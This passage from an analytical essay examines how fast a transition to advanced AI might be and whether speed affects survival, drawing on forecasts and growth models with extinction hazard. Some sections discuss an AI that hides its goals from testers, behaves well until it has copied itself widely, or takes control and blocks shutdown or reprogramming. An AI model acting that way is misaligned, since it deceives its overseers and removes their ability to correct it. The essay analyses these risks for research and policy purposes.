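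The difference between the versions matters less if progress is already fast. Thorstad points out that intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for an explosion. But software efficiency that improves sixfold a year doubles every 4.6 months, so it grows a thousandfold in under four years without accelerating. Thorstad could fairly reply that a model a thousand times as efficient is not a thousand times as intelligent, and his demand for a clear measure of intelligence remains unanswered. Still, a society might have only a few years to adjust even if growth never became hyperbolic.

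The answer to Thorstad also assumes, by default, that AI research labour grows in proportion to effective compute. Copies of a single AI would share its blind spots and lack the variety of training and ideas that newly hired people bring. But every copy would be as good as the original, whereas a company that keeps hiring people eventually runs out of excellent candidates. How well a large team of copies would work can only be settled in practice, and a mistake about it would considerably change the forecast length of the transition.

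### Bottlenecks in the wider economy

Economists make a related objection about tasks instead of ideas, which Jones put in terms of weak links. As machines make some tasks very cheap, the remaining ones take up a growing share of costs and limit growth (the Baumol effect). Suppose a builder spends half the budget on design and half on construction, and every house needs both. Even free designs would let the builder put up only twice as many houses for the same money. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, summarise a 2018 model by Aghion and colleagues in which this effect can limit growth even when automation is nearly complete.

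Erdil and Besiroglu reply that many such objections don't specify how much growth a bottleneck would still allow. They begin with the finding that doubling research effort eventually raises American productivity by only about 25 per cent, which would be far too little to sustain explosive growth if the stock of machines were fixed. But if AI can replace workers, extra output can be invested in machines that add to the workforce. In their model, growth becomes hyperbolic if doubling all the machines would raise output by at least about 60 per cent before counting any new ideas.

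They also estimate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for the economy to grow by more than 30 per cent a year, even without new technology. The condition is

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At 20 per cent saving, the limit is about $15,000, which is also their estimate for an AI as efficient as the human brain at 2023 hardware prices. At 10 per cent, it is only about $5,600. They find that delays of a few years in turning investment into AI workers would lower the growth rate only slightly.

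This reply assumes AI that can do a wide range of human work. The Baumol effect is strongest before AI reaches that point, while important tasks still need people, so it could lengthen the approach to full automation even if growth became explosive afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and think regulation and scarce inputs such as land and energy could limit growth.

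An economic explosion would also be much slower than a software explosion. If output grows by 30 per cent a year, it doubles every 2.6 years and takes 26 years to grow a thousandfold.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast in November 2026, using several methods to estimate when AI would be good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers.

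| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research skill, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help with research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much more they get done | Mid-2028 |

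All of these dates are estimates of when the transition would start, and such estimates have moved a great deal. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An earlier start does not imply a shorter transition, since a takeoff that begins in 2027 could take five years and one that begins in 2040 could take five months.

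Two results in the November update concern the length of the transition. In a simple model by Davidson, superintelligence is around a year away if a software-only singularity happens. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Since they expect the superhuman researcher to arrive during 2027, much of that probability must come from transitions lasting only months.

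METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance, which is a reason to be careful with the model's other predictions. Selecting the few simulations that matched METR's estimate is a sensible use of the evidence, but it assumes that the model's equations were right and only its numbers were wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but could not reach a firm conclusion.

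Erdil gives a software-only singularity a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. He thinks the evidence doesn't justify more confidence that AI could keep improving its own software through many factors of ten with a fixed supply of computers and little new data. His median date for full automation is 2040. In the same debate, Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence within a few years at over 50 per cent. He expects AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly once research speeds up. Erdil's position is consistent with his earlier defence of explosive growth, since that growth would come from building more machines and would not require software to improve on a fixed supply of them.

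Christiano's view is closer to Kokotajlo's. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano estimated a one in three chance that, if nobody slows development, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. That estimate depends on both when the transition starts and how long it lasts, so it doesn't by itself show the length he expects.

People could also lengthen the transition deliberately. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting the share from 64 per cent, the starting level in their example, to 15 per cent would slow software progress to about half its former pace if research labour stayed the same.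 The cap would lengthen the takeoff only if it was still in force then, and a rapid increase in AI labour could make up for the lost computing power.

Kaplan discusses a different limit, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November. Each company would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The level would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But pretraining loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit based on it alone while its models kept getting better at AI research.

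## Whether the speed of the transition decides survival

Proposals to pace AI development assume that a slower transition would be safer. People were debating a version of this idea in 1998. In a message to the Extropians email list on 7 September that year, Finney suggested that new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. He called this "social shear", after the strain in a material whose layers slide past one another, and warned that such strain "often resolves itself catastrophically".

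Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this. He said there had always been many more ideas than people could put into practice, and that how fast society could absorb changes had long limited growth.

Hanson's reply shows that a backlog of unused ideas does no harm by itself. A farmer who ignores a better seed earns less than the neighbours but can switch next year. A backlog becomes dangerous when people who have adopted a new technology can use it to harm people who have not. An attacker who has learned to break into old software can attack any hospital that still runs it, even if the managers are content to upgrade later. Whether social shear ends in catastrophe therefore depends on what falls behind and who can exploit the delay.

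### Incomes, laws and defences that fall behind

In Hanson's model of machine labour, wages can fall faster than saving or redistribution spreads ownership of the machines. A government fund might pay each household a dividend that rises steadily over ten years from nothing to the value of the household's old wage. If wages halve every ten years, the household's income never drops below its starting level. If they halve every two years, as in Hanson's model, its income falls to 65 per cent of that level after about three and a half years and then recovers. If legislators also need three years to set up the fund, income falls to 35 per cent. The household eventually lives on the same dividend in all three cases, but in the last two it must first get through years of reduced income.

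Poverty on that scale could kill many people and make other dangers worse, though it would be unlikely to end humanity by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite evidence that societies spend more on safety and become less likely to go to war as their incomes rise. If total output soared while most people became poorer, societies might lose these benefits just as new dangers appeared.

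Governments also need time to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress within a decade. To illustrate this, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The Manhattan Project then takes three months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

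Human thought would not speed up as much as technology. If it did, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second comparison, in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do. Lawmakers often wait for clear evidence of harm before they act. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock warn that if governments wait until AI's risks are unmistakable to start building the capacity to regulate it, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

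Defence is at a similar disadvantage when it takes longer to install than to design. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and say that building a swarm of drones currently costs much less than protecting against one. To defend against engineered diseases, they suggest stockpiling protective equipment, disinfecting indoor air with ultraviolet light and tracking new pathogens. Even if AI designed all the equipment in a day, people would still have to manufacture it and fit the ultraviolet lamps in millions of buildings.

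### A backlog of software repairs

Software security provides a measured example of such a lag. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent of the total had a recorded repair. The count is a snapshot, so it does not show how long a typical repair takes, and some repairs may be missing from the ledger.

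Despite this backlog, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). But the number of recorded flaws more than doubled, to over 100,000 by mid-November. Attackers therefore exploited about 1,400 flaws in 2026, up from roughly 700 the year before.

The figures give some support to both Finney and Hanson. AI has found flaws much faster than people have repaired them, yet the software industry has kept working. Attackers have bottlenecks too, since they must choose targets, turn a flaw into a working attack and find a way to profit. AI could remove some of those bottlenecks, which would make the unrepaired flaws more dangerous even if their number stopped growing. Recovery is also easier in software, where most attacks cost money and leave time for repairs, whereas an engineered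 disease might need only one release to cause a catastrophe.

### Rivals who race

A fast transition makes a short lead more valuable. If research speeds up tenfold, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. A competitor that skips a month of safety tests gains the equivalent of ten months. Each developer therefore has more reason to skip the tests and more reason to fear that others will. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this competition to favour the least careful companies and countries, and to push the more careful ones to lower their standards.

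Racing between companies is both a cause and a result of fast development, so slowing down would not always make people safer. If a careful company slowed down alone, a less careful rival could take the lead. An agreement that every company would complete the same month of tests might remove much of the danger while hardly changing the pace. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that market structure, resource limits and institutions all affect how developers balance speed against safety. Two transitions of the same length could therefore carry very different risks.

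MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a country might start a war because a rival was about to overtake it, or would soon have missile defences good enough to let it attack without fear of retaliation. A slower transition would give both sides more time to negotiate, but it would also give the threatened country more time to prepare an attack.

### Survival at three speeds

The effect of speed on survival depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over the whole transition gives the total hazard, and the chance of getting through is

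survival = exp(−total hazard)

If a transition lasts ten years with a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year, and the world is safe afterwards, the total hazard is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. If the world reached the same safe state in two years at the same hazard rate, the total hazard would be 0.04 and the chance of survival would be 96 per cent. When speed doesn't affect the hazard rate, a faster transition is safer because it leaves less time for something to go wrong.

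A two-year transition is five times as fast as a ten-year one. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to the speed, to 10 per cent a year, the total hazard over the transition is again 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. If it rises with the square of the speed, to 50 per cent a year, the total is 1 and the chance of survival falls to 37 per cent. The table shows the three cases for transitions of other lengths.

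| Length of transition | Survival if the hazard rate is constant | Survival if it rises in proportion to speed | Survival if it rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| 10 years | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 5 years | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 2 years | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 1 year | 98% | 82% | 14% |

More generally, suppose the hazard rate is proportional to v^ζ (zeta), where v is the speed of the transition and equals 1 for the ten-year transition. The total hazard is then 0.2 × v^(ζ−1), because speed multiplies the yearly hazard by v^ζ and divides the number of years by v. A faster transition reduces the total risk when ζ is below 1 and increases it when ζ is above 1.

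Which column applies depends partly on how quickly people build defences. Suppose the transition brings 20 dangerous technologies, and each stays unguarded until a defence is ready. In the ten-year transition, two arrive each year, so if a defence takes a year to build, about two are unguarded at any time. In the two-year transition, ten arrive each year, but if AI also lets people build defences five times as fast, about two are still unguarded at any time and the hazard rate remains constant.

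If each defence still takes a year, ten technologies are unguarded at once and the hazard rate is five times as high. But each technology is unguarded for a year at either speed, so the total risk is the same. With this fixed lag, a faster transition is more dangerous only if the unguarded threats make one another worse, perhaps because a single overstretched government has to deal with them all. The last column is based on the number of pairs of threats, which grows roughly with the square of the number of threats.

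The social-shear argument is strongest when several problems compete for the same people, money or political attention, and weaker when each has its own experts, who can work without waiting for one another.

### Growth models that include extinction

Most growth models that forecast a singularity have no hazard rate, but some economists have added one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a hazard rate that depends on the level of technology, as it would if the danger came from weapons that already exist. In that model, faster growth never increases the total risk, because society passes through the same dangerous levels but spends less time at each. If society stops permanently at any level with a positive hazard rate, a catastrophe is certain eventually.

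Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let the hazard rate depend on the speed of development, through the exponent ζ. If society takes no precautions, the result is the three cases in the table, with ζ = 1 as the dividing line. They also consider a government that gives up some consumption to reduce the danger. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare and their lives become more valuable to them, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rate may rise and then fall, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution.

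In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation, the hazard rate today is 0.1 per cent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent, and a sudden jump forward by ten years of growth raises it by 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the pattern clear, so 65 per cent is not a forecast.

The government's response can reverse the effect of speed in the last column of the table. If we apply their formula to the fivefold speed-up, using the values from the simulation and assuming safety spending is already under way, the government would cut consumption to 28 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. The hazard rate would then rise from 2 to 3.8 per cent a year instead of to 50, and the probability of surviving the two years would be 93 per cent instead of 37. This calculation ignores any change in how much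 the government values the future.

Few governments could persuade people to give up 72 per cent of their consumption, and in the model people do so immediately. The lags in income and law described earlier suggest that the response would be smaller and later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their policy results assume the best possible policy. They also give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology grows. In that example, humanity has some chance of long-term survival if growth is slow, but none if it is fast enough.

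In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and could easily be high, though not necessarily unlimited. Suppose half of the 2 per cent hazard rate stays constant and the other half rises with the square of the transition's speed. Humanity still has an 82 per cent chance of surviving the ten-year transition. The chance falls to 78 per cent if the transition takes five years or 20, and to 59 per cent if it takes two.

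In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, Web Smith draws a simpler lesson from the paper, that risk "is outrun" and waiting only prolongs the danger. But Smith also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's exception for cases where ζ is above 1. Smith's conclusion holds only when the extra risk in those cases is small enough.

Charles Jones assumes a hazard rate for extinction and asks how much of that risk people would accept in return for growth. An article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) describes an example in which AI raises consumption 50-fold over 40 years but has a 1 per cent chance of ending the world each year, which gives a 33 per cent chance of extinction over the whole period. People would accept that gamble if their welfare rose with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling was worth as much as the last. In *The A.I.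 Dilemma*, Jones finds that people who are more averse to risk would be far more cautious, because they gain little from further consumption once they are rich.

This model captures little about the speed of the transition. The Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance's summary of a lecture by Jones, *Markus Academy Chad Jones 26 May 2023* (2023), describes it as a static model in which the decision is how intensively to use AI, which can be thought of as years of use. More use brings more growth and more risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones implicitly sets ζ to 1, so developing the same technology sooner does not change the total risk.

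In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones values avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death at $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5 per cent of output a year, provided the spending works. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1 per cent of output a year in most scenarios, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Such spending could make people safer without slowing the transition, but only if researchers know how to use the money to reduce the risk in time.

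Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, derive most of the danger from AI's goals. They write the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare, and p₄ is the chance that, if its goals are good at first, it cannot correct them when circumstances change. With all four at 50 per cent, the result is 19 per cent. The formula has no term for speed, so speed could affect the result only by changing one of the four probabilities.

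Growiec and Prettner also ask how much risk would be worth taking. In one case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, and the planner discounts future welfare at 3 per cent a year. With Jones's logarithmic preferences, the planner would accept a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Raising the measure of risk aversion from 1 to 1.5 lowers the acceptable chance to 0.28 per cent. Economists who agreed about the hazard could therefore still disagree about whether to build the AI.

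In another version, the danger builds gradually as a side effect of growth, for example through pollution or the spread of weapons. An AI with fixed goals takes no precautions, and the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at the lowest level in the model, humanity's expected lifespan is inversely proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so quadrupling the growth rate halves the expected lifespan. Slower growth delays extinction in this model but never prevents it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more hopeful about growth because in their model a richer society can eventually make itself safe.

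### Whether slowness leaves time to correct mistakes

Hanson thought a decade-long transition would give testers enough time to notice an AI that did not do what its owners wanted. Growiec and Prettner answer that once an AI has taken control of important decisions, it will not let people switch it off or reprogram it, so developers would have to get its goals right on the first critical try. If the goals were wrong, it would not matter whether the rest of the transition took two years or 20.

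That answer is convincing about what happens after a takeover, but time before one could still affect p₃, the chance that the AI has bad goals. Growiec and Prettner themselves list short timelines and racing among the reasons alignment is hard. So even if misaligned goals would be fatal at any speed, a slower approach could make them less likely.

The value of extra time depends on how easily people can detect the problem. If testers have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering that an AI has hidden goals, they have a 47 per cent chance of finding out within six months and a 92 per cent chance within two years. If the AI hides its goals so well that the monthly chance is 0.5 per cent, the figures are 3 and 11 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that an AI could behave well throughout training and reveal its aims only after it had copied itself widely. Better tests would help more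 against such an AI than extra months with poor ones.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from having a powerful AI in operation and builds up every month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger AI whose properties nobody yet knows, and depends on how far AI advances. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and doesn't change step hazard, so it helps only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

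Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which an 18-month takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of ending in permanent loss of human control, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. If half of that were state hazard, stretching the takeoff to three years without more safety research would raise the total to 2.08 and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5 per cent. Safety research would have to reduce both hazards by a third just to bring the chance back to 75 per cent.

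In Gan's main scenario, a regulator wants to keep the hazard at roughly 1 per cent a month or less without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. The limit on delay reflects an estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Without protection, the final AI would be about 57 times as hazardous as the regulator allows, so safety researchers have to halve the hazard nearly six times. With all of the company's computing power and the productivity in Gan's central case, they would need about 17 of the 30 months available. At half that productivity, they would need 34 months, and the regulator could not meet both aims.

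One policy in the paper improves safety without slowing the takeoff itself. The company first spends some time on safety research alone and then follows its original development path. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's delay it could follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and move the difference to safety research. Even with safety research less productive than in the central case, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, although the takeoff still lasts 18 months. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

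This is a good reason to separate the length of the transition from the time available to prepare for it. In Gan's scenario, preparation makes most of the difference. But the numbers are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The policy also depends on lessons from weaker AIs still applying to stronger ones. If they didn't, people could spend a year learning to control the AI they had and still fail on the first critical try with its successor.

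### Dangers that would remain if alignment succeeded

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think everything depends on alignment. An AI that reliably obeyed its owners would remove the danger of an AI takeover but make it easier for people to seize power. Dictators today need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with an obedient automated army and civil service would need far fewer supporters and might stay in power much longer. Economists who study existential risk usually include permanent losses of human welfare as well as extinction, so a tyranny that could not be overthrown could qualify as a catastrophe even if everyone survived.

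They list many other decisions that a fast transition would force on people within a few years. Governments might have to decide whether digital minds have rights, who may claim resources in space, and how to stop small groups from making new weapons. Mistakes about rights or resources might not kill anyone at the time, but they could be hard to reverse. A country that claimed most of the resources in the solar system during a brief technological lead could keep its advantage long after others had matched its technology.

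An aligned superintelligence could help with many of these problems, which is a reason not to slow everything down. Faster medical research could produce a vaccine before an engineered disease spread, and AI negotiators might find agreements that human diplomats had missed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, though they do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than ordinary progress. They want protective technologies to come as early as possible.

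Some problems would arise before such an AI existed, and some solutions would work only if people agreed on them beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement to share power after human-level AI arrives. Companies and countries have more reason to sign one while any of them might still lose the race. Once one has won, it has little to gain by sharing, even if the rest of the transition is slow.
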